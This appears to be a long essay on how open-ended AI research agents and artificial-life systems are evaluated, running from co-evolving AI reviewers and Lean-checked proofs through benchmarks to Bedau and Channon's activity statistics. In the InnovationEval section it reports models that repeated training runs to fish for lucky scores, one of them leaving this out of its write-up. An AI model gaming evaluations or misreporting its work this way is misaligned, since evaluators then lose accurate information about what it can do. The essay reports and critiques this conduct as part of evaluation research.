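Writing a paper is harder to score than predicting a decision about one, because a new paper has no past decision to check against. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI reviewer to score new papers and lets the reviewer evolve alongside the writer. The same design pairs a proof writer with a grader, and a coder with a code reviewer. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

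In each *epoch* of the run, one frozen reviewer scores all the writers, so their results are comparable. Meanwhile, the search produces rival reviewers and tests them on an *anchor*, a fixed set of cases with known answers. For papers, the anchor is 100 submissions, half of which human reviewers accepted. For proofs, it is a set of proofs graded by human experts.

At the end of an epoch, a rival reviewer replaces the current one only if it scores higher on the anchor. The score is a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of the plausible values given the results. For example, a reviewer that is right on 40 of 50 cases scores about 0.69, while one that is right on 9 of 10 scores about 0.64 because there is less evidence for it. After a replacement, the program erases every score that depended on the old reviewer and keeps the rest, such as the results of running code.

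A smaller experiment shows why replacing the reviewer can help. When Iacob and colleagues kept one reviewer for the whole run, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's papers in the set that guided the search, so it could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one. Replacing reviewers prevented this and produced reviewers that agreed more often with the human decisions.

The main comparison was between the Red Queen machine and a system that used the Huxley machine's search with evaluators that never changed. With a comparable amount of computing, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8 percent of the papers from the Red Queen machine's writer and 21.8 percent of those from the other system's best writer. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen run itself, but the other three also accepted more of that run's papers. No human reviewer read any of the papers, so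 the result doesn't show that the research was sound.

Three AI graders scored the systems' proofs out of 7. The Red Queen machine's best prover averaged 4.33, compared with 3.73 for the fixed-evaluator system's prover and 4.07 for a human-designed prover. One of the graders had evolved alongside the Red Queen prover. Without that grader's scores, the averages were 4.03, 3.60 and 4.08, so the Red Queen prover no longer led the human-designed one.

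On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the evolved coder solved 82.1 percent of the 28 tasks kept aside for the final test, compared with 75.0 percent for the fixed-evaluator system. The difference is again only two tasks.

It is also doubtful that better code reviews produced this difference. Every reviewer except the last accepted more than 80 percent of the patches that failed their tests, and Iacob and colleagues concede that such a reviewer gives the search almost no signal. The winning coder appeared while one of these lenient reviewers was in use. Most of the accepted changes in that run edited code that the coder and reviewer shared, so work on the reviewer may have helped the coder through that shared code.

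### Whether the anchor is a fixed objective

The anchor scores every evaluator and never changes, so it is a fixed objective for the evaluators. The Red Queen machine now applies the fixed objective to the reviewers instead of the papers they judge.

Iacob and colleagues prove a precise limit on how many times the reviewer can change. If the program checks every candidate reviewer on all N cases in the anchor and weights each case equally, a new reviewer must get at least one more case right than the one it replaces. There can therefore be at most N replacements, or 100 for an anchor of 100 papers, however long the run lasts.

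Moving the objective up a level is still useful, because decisions about 100 old papers can help find a reviewer to score a new paper, even though they cannot score it directly. How well this works depends on the anchor. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets reviewers drift, while a good one limits them to the distinctions found in its cases.

To get past this limit, they add a target that changes during the run. After a reviewer is replaced, the program collects the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. These rejections make up a quarter of a reviewer's score, and the rest still comes from the human decisions.

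The addition corrected a bias toward AI-written papers. The fixed-evaluator system's reviewer had accepted them at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones, whereas the new reviewer accepted both at about 30 percent. But the new reviewer agreed with the human decisions 80 percent of the time, down from 84 percent for the reviewer it replaced. The rule also counts every collected paper as one to reject, although nobody has checked whether some deserved acceptance. If a writer produced a good paper that the old reviewer accepted, later reviewers would earn credit for rejecting it.

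The writing tasks also stay fixed. The writer works from the titles and abstracts of existing papers, so the run tests how well an agent can write up someone else's research question but doesn't test whether it can find a new one.

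## What fixed tests have achieved and what they leave out

In 2026 AI systems helped solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and in each case people had written down the target beforehand. Stanley and Lehman had argued that aiming at a goal helps less the more ambitious the goal is. These goals were very ambitious, so the proofs are the best evidence against that view.

### Proofs that a computer can check

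On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on the Lean community blog.

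Nobody can read 17 million lines in a day. The certificate instead rests on four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026):

1. Is the statement correct? Alpöge's target was the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it 16 months before the proof appeared, so Alpöge could not word it to suit the proof.
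2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people built the library and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Separate proofs, which take set theory for granted, show that two of these checkers never let a false proof through.

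These checks block the obvious ways to pass without succeeding, such as changing the statement or adding assumptions. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms and that all 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte. Goodhart's law hardly applies here because a sound proof checker accepts only proofs, whereas Karl Sims's creatures could be fast without walking.

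The success on the Riemann hypothesis followed another on September 8, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote out its results in full in Lean.

A proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof of the final theorem, and it rejects a nearly finished proof just as it rejects a blank page. The score therefore stays flat until the proof is complete, which makes it deceptive in Lehman and Stanley's sense. Lean can confirm each intermediate result but not whether that result leads toward the goal, so Alpöge and Claude had to judge that themselves. A fixed target can evidently work when the searcher knows enough about the subject to choose the next step without help from the score. The proofs are weaker evidence about programs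 that simply breed new candidates from whatever scores highest.

The proof also builds directly on stepping stones from Mathlib, whose contributors had formalized many areas of mathematics for their own reasons.

People chose both problems as well. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis, and generations of mathematicians found that many other results depended on it. A proof checker can't help with that choice, because it accepts any valid proof, even one that 2 + 2 = 4. It also can't identify which parts of a proof are valuable. When the certificate appeared, KIberblick noted that nobody had yet understood the argument. Mathematicians will have to study it to find out whether any of its intermediate results are more useful than the theorem.

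### Holding back an invention

Most research has no equivalent of a proof checker. Evaluators can instead withhold a recent invention from an agent and see whether the agent comes up with anything as good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test, InnovationEval, which the research group Epoch AI built around a single paper. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

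Two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, but no internet access, to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. The evaluators measured each new technique's gain over the existing one as a share of SDPO's gain. For example, if the existing technique scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new one that scored 53.5 would have achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain.

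Sol's technique achieved 35 percent on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. It achieved 15 percent when compared at similar running times and without the parts that broke the rules. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

The raw scores looked better than this because both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol did not mention its own in its write-up. The evaluators had to check the work by hand to discount these gains, so they could not have reached their verdict from the fixed score alone.

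InnovationEval is more open than Woolley and Stanley's search for the Picbreeder skull, because any technique with a large enough gain would pass, even one unlike SDPO. But an agent that discovered something else, such as why a standard technique works, would get no credit if it failed to raise the score. The test also compares each agent with one published success. Nobody knows how many other ideas human researchers tried and dropped over the same period, so it is hard to infer general research ability from the 15 percent figure.

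A pass on a test like this also soon stops being evidence of invention, because newer models may already know the solution. While Epoch AI was finishing the study, models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, searched the starting code for "SDPO" and got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the technique. Even so, none of the models that knew the paper matched its results. They had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

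### Measuring the distance to a perfect score

RSI Bench needs no hidden invention, because it compares agents with the best score that is possible in theory. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that builds them. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, present 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, such as choosing training data and making models run faster. Each task supplies a working baseline, and the score is the share of the remaining gap that the agent closes:

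gap closed = (agent's result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

On one task, the baseline solves 11 percent of the problems, so an agent that solves 74 percent scores (74 − 11)/(100 − 11), or 71 percent.

An agent has up to 12 hours on a high-end GPU and can test its work on a validation script as often as it likes. The grader then runs the submission on a hidden test, which penalizes submissions that fit only the validation data. Before a task enters the benchmark, other agents try to cheat its grader, and the designers block any trick that works.

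Yi and Gosai ran 13 models three times on every task. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7 percent of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4 percent. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 24.9 percent. On pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2 percent.

These percentages depend on where the designers set the upper limit. For some tasks the limit is an error of zero, and Yi and Gosai acknowledge that the theoretical best is not always achievable. Suppose a baseline has an error of 3.0, no method can get below 2.0, and an agent reaches 2.7. The agent has closed 10 percent of the gap to zero but 30 percent of the achievable gap. A low score may therefore mean that the agent did badly or that little improvement was possible.

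The average can also hide an exceptional result. An agent that reached the theoretical best on one task and matched the baseline on the other 44 would score 2.2 percent, far below an agent with modest gains everywhere. Yet the first agent might have made the more important discovery. The hidden tests also miss discoveries outside the assigned task. If an agent working on training data happened to find a way to make models run faster, that task's test would not measure the improvement. A person might notice it in the agent's written summary, but the score comes from the hidden test.

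### Vague goals with exact tests

InnovationEval and RSI Bench both specify what the agent should improve, whereas *Aspire* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) gave agents only a broad goal, along the lines of "become a better physicist". The agent had to decide what the goal meant, find training data, choose a method and test its own progress. It could retrain the model's weights or edit the *harness*, the surrounding software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *Aspire* then tested the result on 520 hidden, expert-written questions covering six goals.

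The agents could complete the cycle of training and editing, but they rarely got much better. Retraining brought few, unstable gains. The best harness an agent produced scored below one that people had engineered. Agents often trained on unsuitable data and relied on their own narrow tests, and some lost earlier improvements by continuing the cycle.

*RSI-Env* (2026) directly compares vague and explicit goals. Its agents tried to improve themselves under three conditions: a general goal, a goal that named an ability such as reasoning or knowledge, and feedback from benchmarks. The table shows scores on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench), competition mathematics (AIME) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). An agent passed a Terminal-Bench task if it succeeded in at least one of three tries.

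| Guidance | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | AIME 2026 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General goal | 9.0% | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Named ability | 14.6% | 53.3% | 88.0% |
| Benchmark feedback | 18.0% | 60.0% | 65.6% |

Benchmark feedback doubled the score on Terminal-Bench relative to the general goal, but gave the worst result on SimpleQA. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the differences there amount to a problem or two. Agents could also make progress without explicit targets. Under the general goal, one raised its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 65.2 to 73.2 percent by changing only its harness.

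Both studies, though, gave the agent vague instructions but used fixed tests to decide whether it had improved. An agent trying to become a better physicist might learn to design good experiments, but if the hidden questions covered only calculations, it would appear to have learned nothing.

Human graders can notice things that a fixed list of questions leaves out. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton used them in a "shadow evaluation", which Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) describes. They gave an AI system the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing per question, and asked the original researchers to grade what it wrote. The system ran hundreds of experiments and made some modest findings, but the researchers gave it only 2 and 1 out of 6. They knew the subject well enough to recognize an unexpected result, but they had also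 spent months on their own answers, which could make them slow to value different ones.

### When models outgrow a test

Even a good benchmark becomes less useful as models improve. Once all the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, the benchmark is *saturated* and can no longer show which model is best. A 2026 study of sixty language-model benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues found that saturation is now the norm, according to a position paper by Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues from the same year.

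Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a mathematical model of this decline. They give each question a discriminating power, which measures how well it separates the leading models:

discriminating power = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is largest when its input is zero, so a question is most useful when its difficulty matches the ability of the leading models. They all get much easier questions right and much harder ones wrong. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a question leaks into training data or developers tune their models to its format.

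The benchmark's validity, B, is the weighted sum of these powers over all its questions. The variance of the random error in the scores is proportional to 1/B², so halving B doubles the typical error. Restoring B requires new questions at the level of the best models, and Esposito and Zhang assume that these become ever more expensive because few experts can write them. They derive the decline in B from assumptions and do not fit the formula to data, but the decline matches what has happened to many benchmarks. For example, models overtook people within eighteen months on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks.

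Tests of long tasks have run into a related problem. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model starts to fail. In June, METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of software tasks and found that the estimate depended heavily on how it treated certain attempts. When it discarded them, several of the longest tasks had no data left, and the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. R&D World reports that METR did not consider any of its figures robust. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

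Evaluators can deal with saturation by adding harder tasks, as RSI Bench's designers plan to do, but this doesn't help with abilities the benchmark never covered. Esposito and Zhang's formula puts difficulty and capability on a single scale, and a system that becomes good at something new does not move along it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmarks tend to stick to tasks that are easy to grade, so the new tasks may well have the same gaps as the old ones.

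Goodhart's law assumes that the goal stays fixed while the measure diverges from it. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that the goal can change too, because researchers may come to define an ability by the test for it and then stop noticing any difference between the two. Kalaitzidis proposes specifying the mechanism an ability requires and rejecting any benchmark that a system can pass without it. By that standard, comparing the pixels of the two Picbreeder skulls would fail as a test of orderly internal structure. Kalaitzidis works through one example, a proposal for machines that learn by themselves, but reports no experiment showing that benchmarks designed this way predict behavior any better.

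### Ideas that become useful later

In biology, an *exaptation* is a trait that evolved for one function and later became important for another. Some jaw bones of early mammals, for instance, became part of the middle ear. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) applies the concept to research. An idea can find a new use only if it survives until somebody needs it. When one way of scoring dominates a field, ideas that score badly lose funding, publications and people. The field then misses some later discoveries, and its scores cannot measure what it missed. Lotfi and colleagues call this loss the "exaptation tax".

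They support the argument with cases from science and computing:

| Idea | Original purpose | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann's geometry, 1854 | Pure mathematics | General relativity |
| Reverse-mode differentiation, 1970 | Analyzing rounding errors | Training neural networks |
| Graphics processors | Drawing images on a screen | Training neural networks |
| Attention, 2014 | Machine translation | Language models and protein structure prediction |
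| U-Net, 2015 | Marking regions in medical images | Generating images |

These cases show that exaptation happens, but not that fixed objectives prevent it. Engineers had optimized graphics processors for one narrow purpose, and the result suited another. The attention mechanism came from translation researchers, who had their own evaluation standards. Such cases support having many different objectives at once, which fits Lotfi and colleagues' view that the problem is one dominant way of scoring, not any single benchmark.

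The history of machine translation comes closer to showing that fixed tests can do harm. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical methods did better on benchmarks and dominated until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that neural systems became competitive only when computing power, data and training methods had matured. The benchmarks may therefore have correctly ranked the early neural systems lower, but they could not measure how much those systems would improve. Similarly, a coding agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform.

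Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but reduce their influence. A conference could rank papers separately for novelty and for benchmark performance and accept the best from each list. It could choose partly by lottery among papers of nearly equal merit. Organizers could treat sharp disagreement among experts about a paper as a sign of a new direction instead of averaging their opinions. Lotfi and colleagues also propose long-term funding and protected venues for work that can't yet compete on the usual measures. They admit that nobody can tell in advance which neglected ideas deserve this support, so they would give it for a limited time and later check what it produced.

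Benchmarks have served AI extremely well, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that they could only select from ideas that already existed, and that neural networks survived two long periods of neglect because a few people kept working on them. In their phrase, selection by benchmark "has harvested more than it has planted". They add that AI now faces a different kind of question. Whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who asks, but whether a system is safe or aligned with human values depends on standards that people still have to work out. The success of benchmarks on the first kind of question therefore doesn't show that they will work for the second.

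The first part of this reply is correct but incomplete. The Riemann proof also drew on a large stock of human mathematics, but using existing ideas is hard to separate from producing new ones. According to the Lean community blog, the proof contains new ideas that mathematicians have yet to explain. Those may find other uses, in which case work on a fixed target will have added to the stock. The second part is largely a concession to the objection as it applies to capabilities. It still matters for open-ended systems, because nobody can write down beforehand what would count as success for them either.

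Critics can also say that the argument is unfalsifiable, since nobody can observe a discovery that never happened. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot name the lost ideas, but they compare their position with the case for protecting biodiversity, which people accept without knowing which species will prove essential. They also cite a study by Klinger and colleagues of about 110,000 AI papers, which found that the variety of topics had stopped growing, though they say that computing costs and industry influence contributed.

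The comparison with species is weaker than it looks. An extinct species can't be recovered, but the 1970 thesis on rounding errors stayed in the library until others saw its relevance. Neglecting a published idea may usually just delay its use, which is serious but easier to repair. Experiments that nobody runs are closer to an extinction. Even if the comparison holds, it supports devoting some resources to neglected work without indicating how much.

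The argument is also easier to test than the reply suggests. In software, researchers can run the same search with and without an archive of low-scoring artifacts. Zhang and colleagues did this with the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the version that discarded those artifacts did much worse. The proposed lottery would allow a similar comparison for human research. A conference could choose at random among papers of nearly equal merit, follow the accepted and rejected ones for ten years, and count how often other fields used ideas from each group. A clear difference would show that acceptance affects whether ideas find new uses. If there were no clear difference, rejected ideas would have found new uses about as often as accepted ones.

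## Measuring whether new things persist and are built on

Counting how often people later use an idea is one way to judge it without deciding beforehand what it is for. Artificial-life researchers have long judged evolving systems similarly, by recording how long each new thing survives, and some also trace what descends from it. These measures do not refer to a goal, so a new thing can score well without resembling anything the researchers had in mind.

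### Counting survival

Bedau and Packard's activity statistics are based on the idea that a useful innovation tends to last. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998), Bedau, Snyder and Packard used them to build a test for unbounded evolution. The researchers first choose which components to follow, such as genes, whole genomes or families of species. Each component i has a counter, aᵢ(t), which rises by one at every time step the component exists. If the component is absent at time t, its counter is zero.

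Four statistics come from these counters:

- Diversity, D(t), is the number of components that exist at time t.
- Total activity, A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t), is the sum of all the counters.
- Mean activity is A(t) / D(t).
- New activity is (1/D(t)) × Σ aᵢ(t), where the sum includes only counters between a lower limit a₀ and an upper limit a₁.

The lower limit excludes components that have not yet persisted long enough to count, and the upper limit excludes those that passed the lower limit long ago. In the example below, the limits are 2 and 3. Component A survives throughout, B dies out after step 2, and C appears at step 3.

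| Step | A | B | C | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | – | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | – | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 6 | – | 4 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Total activity does not change at step 3 because the system loses B's accumulated count. At step 6 the total is still rising, although nothing new has appeared since C and new activity has dropped to zero. A system that keeps its old components and produces no new ones would show this pattern indefinitely. The test therefore requires both a growing total and continuing new activity.

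### A shadow population without selection

Components can also survive by luck. To estimate the effect of luck, Bedau and colleagues run a *neutral shadow* alongside the real population. Whenever a real creature is born, a randomly chosen shadow creature reproduces, with the same mutation rate, and whenever a real creature dies, a random shadow creature dies too. Genes don't affect which shadow creatures survive or reproduce, so the researchers subtract the shadow's activity from the real activity and attribute the remainder to adaptation. They also set the limits for new activity just below and above the point at which a counter is equally likely to come from either population.

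The corrected statistics place each system in one of three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| 2. Bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3. Unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

In class 3, total activity grows without limit because it equals diversity times mean activity. A quantity counts as "unbounded" here only if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, does not approach zero as the run continues. A quantity that grows like the square root of time therefore counts as bounded, even though it keeps growing.

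Bedau and colleagues applied the test to John Holland's Echo, a world in which agents fight, trade and mate according to strings of letters in their genomes. When mutations were very rare, a single genome filled the world, and when they were very common, almost every child differed from its parent, so no useful genome could spread. Both settings gave class 1. With moderate mutation, frequent encounters and a fairly high tax on the agents' resources, useful genomes kept appearing and Echo reached class 2. It never reached class 3 because its diversity stayed bounded. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) had compared two other worlds with the fossil record. Neither showed the strong growth in total activity and diversity found in the fossils, as *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho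 and Sinapayen, 2026) recounts.

The fossil record was the only example of class 3. Bedau and colleagues used two collections, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. In both, diversity kept growing over the long run despite mass extinctions.

The test was easier for the fossil record than for Echo, though, because nobody can run a shadow of life on Earth. The researchers instead assumed that any family that left fossils had adaptive value. The class 3 classification also depends on growth in diversity, and they acknowledge that diversity can appear to grow even if it did not, because recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones.

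### Geb

In Alastair Channon's world Geb, up to 400 agents live on a 20-by-20 grid. Each agent's genes contain rules for growing a neural network, which receives signals from nearby agents' networks and controls when the agent turns, moves, mates or kills. Geb has no formula for fitness, so which genes spread depends entirely on what the agents do to one another.

*Passing the ALife test* (Channon, 2001) reported that Geb was the first self-contained artificial system to reach class 3. Channon used parts of the growth rules as components and counted only rules that an agent actually used. A typical run lasted six million steps and included more than 580 million births. Total and mean activity grew much faster than in the shadow, and new activity stayed positive. Diversity remained bounded, as expected in such a small population, but mean activity kept growing. Bedau and colleagues had noted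 that this combination would also make total activity unbounded, but had never seen it. Seventeen of 20 runs followed this pattern. Two others nearly died out, and in one the only surviving species stopped reproducing.

Channon then found two flaws in the test. After millions of steps, the shadow's genes are very different from the real population's, so it no longer shows how the real components would fare by luck. The mean is also easy to inflate, because when diversity is bounded, a single component that never dies is enough to raise it forever. The median counter doesn't have this problem, but Geb's median also grew in the shadow, and it appeared bounded once the shadow's median was subtracted. Channon judged that Geb's success was not yet conclusive.

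Channon (2006), in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, corrected both flaws. Every 1,000 steps, the program records which components exist and then resets the shadow to an exact copy of the real population. At the next record, it updates each component's score separately:

change in score = (1 if it exists in the real run, otherwise 0) − (1 if it exists in the shadow, otherwise 0)

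A component does not add to its score when it survives in both populations, because luck alone would have preserved it. For example, if a component appears in 10 records in a row and the shadow loses it four times, its score is 4. Under the original method, its count would have been 10.

This method also gives a natural threshold for new activity. A useless component should gain and lose points equally often, so the lowest score in a run shows roughly how far luck can move a component's score in either direction. In Geb, no score fell to −30, so Channon set the threshold at +30 and counted each component as newly significant only once, when it first reached that score.

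Geb passed the corrected test too. In a typical run, the total, mean and median all kept growing while new activity stayed positive. Five of the 20 runs were exceptions. Three nearly died out, and in two the only remaining species stopped reproducing.

### Whether the test can be fooled

Researchers have tried to pass the test with systems that are clearly not open-ended. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), Maley presented toy models meant to show unbounded activity, and took their "underwhelming success" as a sign that open-ended evolution must involve something more. Channon disputes that the models passed, because one had less new activity than its shadow, another had lower mean activity than its shadow, and Maley examined both only during their early growth.

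Stout and Spector tried again in 2005 with populations that drifted at random, pursued a fixed goal or faced a goal that changed at regular intervals. None reached class 3 under the corrected method. With simple goals, components lasted when the goal stayed the same but innovation stopped, while a changing goal brought new components and made the old ones useless.

Switching to the median leaves another loophole. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019) point out in *The MODES Toolbox* that natural selection can preserve a component simply because any change to it would be harmful. If slightly more than half of the components are preserved this way, the median rises forever. The rest still supply new activity as they come and go, even if they don't accumulate, so the system could reach class 3.

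Examining Geb's agents could settle whether this is happening there, but the agents are hard to understand. Channon could explain the first two stages. Early on, agents that spun in circles while mating and killing took over, and the signals from their networks kept their neighbors active. Then "rebels" evolved, which picked up those signals and turned to attack the spinners. Later networks were too complicated to interpret. The statistics indicate that Geb kept accumulating useful rules, but nobody can say what most of them were for. Channon considers this a significant weakness and recommends building worlds in which people can see what has evolved.

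### A procedure with five steps

*A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, 2024) combines these methods with a test of complexity. "Tokyo Type 1", a category from a series of workshops, means the ongoing generation of interesting new kinds of entities and interactions. The procedure counts an entity as an interesting new kind if it contains a component that has newly passed the threshold for adaptive significance. Channon acknowledges that this excludes anything interesting that gives no survival advantage.

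1. Check whether total activity grows without limit, before any correction for luck. Only life on Earth, Geb and an ecosystem simulation by Pichler had shown this.
2. Build a shadow, reset it regularly and calculate the corrected scores.
3. Check whether the corrected total and median keep growing while new activity stays positive. Geb was the only self-contained artificial system to have done so.
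4. Raise the physical limits, such as population size and memory, and check whether the maximum complexity rises each time. Only Geb had undergone this test, and it passed.
5. Measure how quickly the maximum complexity rises as the limits do.

No real system can have unbounded complexity, because computers run out of memory and the Earth has a finite number of atoms, so the fourth step replaces that idea. If a ceiling keeps rising as researchers add resources, a lack of resources is probably limiting the system.

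Geb did poorly on the fifth step because its complexity grew only with the logarithm of its size. Channon estimates that a population of 6.4 quadrillion agents, a trillion times the largest tested, would allow an agent about 53 active "genes", while a roundworm has about 20,000 protein-coding genes. A system can therefore pass every test for ongoing innovation and still innovate far too slowly to produce anything like the living world.

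De Pinho and Sinapayen applied the first three steps to the Tree of Life Simulation, a world in which agents eat one another and branch into species. They counted each value of an inherited trait, such as a speed of 3, as a component, and ran the simulation 20 times for two million steps. Total activity appeared unbounded in eight runs, bounded in four and unclear in eight. After they used a shadow to correct for luck, all 20 runs failed, with new activity at zero most of the time.

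They classified the curves by eye, so someone else might sort the unclear runs differently. They also suggest that the simulation might pass if they followed individuals or species instead of trait values. This is one form of the wider objection that researchers must choose which components to follow before they know what will evolve.

### The MODES toolbox

Shadow runs are hard to build because the programmer has to find every point in the system where selection happens. Three classes are also too coarse to show whether a small change to a system has helped. Dolson and colleagues therefore designed MODES (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems) to place systems on a continuous scale.

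MODES replaces the shadow with a *persistence filter*. The program labels every organism alive at a given moment, and offspring inherit the labels. After t generations, the program keeps only those original organisms that still have living descendants. It then tests each position in their genomes by removing or disabling it, and discards positions that make no difference to fitness. What remains goes into four scores:

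- *Change* is the number of genomes that were not in the previous filtered set.
- *Novelty* is the number of genomes that have not been in any earlier filtered set.
- *Complexity* is the largest number of useful positions in any one genome.
- *Ecology* reflects how many kinds of genome coexist and how evenly. Its formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of kind i.

Suppose the first check finds genome P, the second finds Q and R, and the third finds P and Q. At the third check, change is 1 because P was absent from the second set, but novelty is 0 because P was in the first. Ecology is 1 bit if P and Q are equally common. If they split 90 to 10, it is 0.47 bits.

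Dolson and colleagues tried the scores on two systems whose behavior they already knew. The first evolved strings of 20 bits toward a fixed fitness function, in which each bit's contribution depended on its neighbors. As expected, change and novelty fell nearly to zero, and complexity usually rose to its ceiling of 20 and stopped. In a variant where organisms lost fitness if they resembled others, change stayed high and ecology rose, but novelty did not, apparently because the population was cycling through genomes it had already found. The change score alone would have made this look like continuing innovation.

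The second system was Avida, a world of computer programs that copy themselves. In an environment that rewarded programs for performing logical operations, complexity was still rising at the end of the runs. Without those rewards, it rose at first, then dropped and leveled off as the programs became more efficient at copying themselves. Novelty declined slowly, probably because improvements became harder to find.

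The scores are useful for experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. In 2018, Soros used an early version of them to study Chromaria, a world of colored creatures that can reproduce only after finding a place that matches their own colors. She tested three conditions: creatures must meet a minimum requirement before reproducing, new kinds of creatures must create new ways to meet that requirement, and creatures must decide for themselves how to interact with the world. New species kept appearing only when all three were in place.

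The persistence filter is less strict than a shadow. In the bit-string experiments, a high mutation rate produced the most lasting novelty while reducing complexity. Dolson and colleagues attribute the novelty to drift, which carried some new lineages past the filter by chance. Their filter lasted N generations in a population of N organisms. A longer filter would remove more of these lineages, but without selection, one lineage typically needs about 2N generations to replace all the others, and sometimes much longer.

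Channon objects that a filter based on persistence cannot separate what persists because it is useful from what persists by luck, which the shadow was designed to do. Dolson and colleagues had already noted that their filter lets some drift through, but they saw this mainly as an advantage because drift can be an important part of evolution. That may suit a biologist studying how populations change, but it is less helpful for judging whether a system is still innovating, because the highest novelty score in their own tests went to a population that mutated too fast to keep its gains.

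### Hintze's model

Scores for complexity and diversity can also rise in a system that does nothing interesting. Arend Hintze built such a system in 2019, the very simple model whose products Packard and colleagues found statistically much the same. As Taylor (2020) describes it in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, every agent starts at the center of a flat grid and follows a path encoded in its genome as a list of left, right and forward moves. It earns points for each square it crosses, but fewer if many other agents crossed that square too.

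Hintze measured complexity as the size of each genome after compression with a standard program. He measured diversity by taking one genome from each run and counting the edits needed to turn one into another. Both measures grew exponentially, but the agents only walked along different paths. A long, irregular path is hard to compress and unlike any other, so the agents could raise both scores by wandering.

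The model is a more serious problem for complexity scores like the one in MODES than for the activity statistics. Almost any move that takes an agent to an uncrowded square affects its fitness, so the MODES score would probably count most of the genome as useful. The model is not a direct counterexample to the activity statistics, because these results concern the genomes and not how long components lasted.

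Hintze concluded that the field needs better definitions of complexity and diversity, and that pursuing open-endedness for its own sake is a distraction. Taylor agrees about the definitions but does not think the pursuit is a distraction. Thomas Ray's Tierra produced complex and varied programs early on, then stopped producing anything significant. Researchers began studying open-ended evolution to find out why such systems stop, and setting a higher standard for complexity would not explain that.

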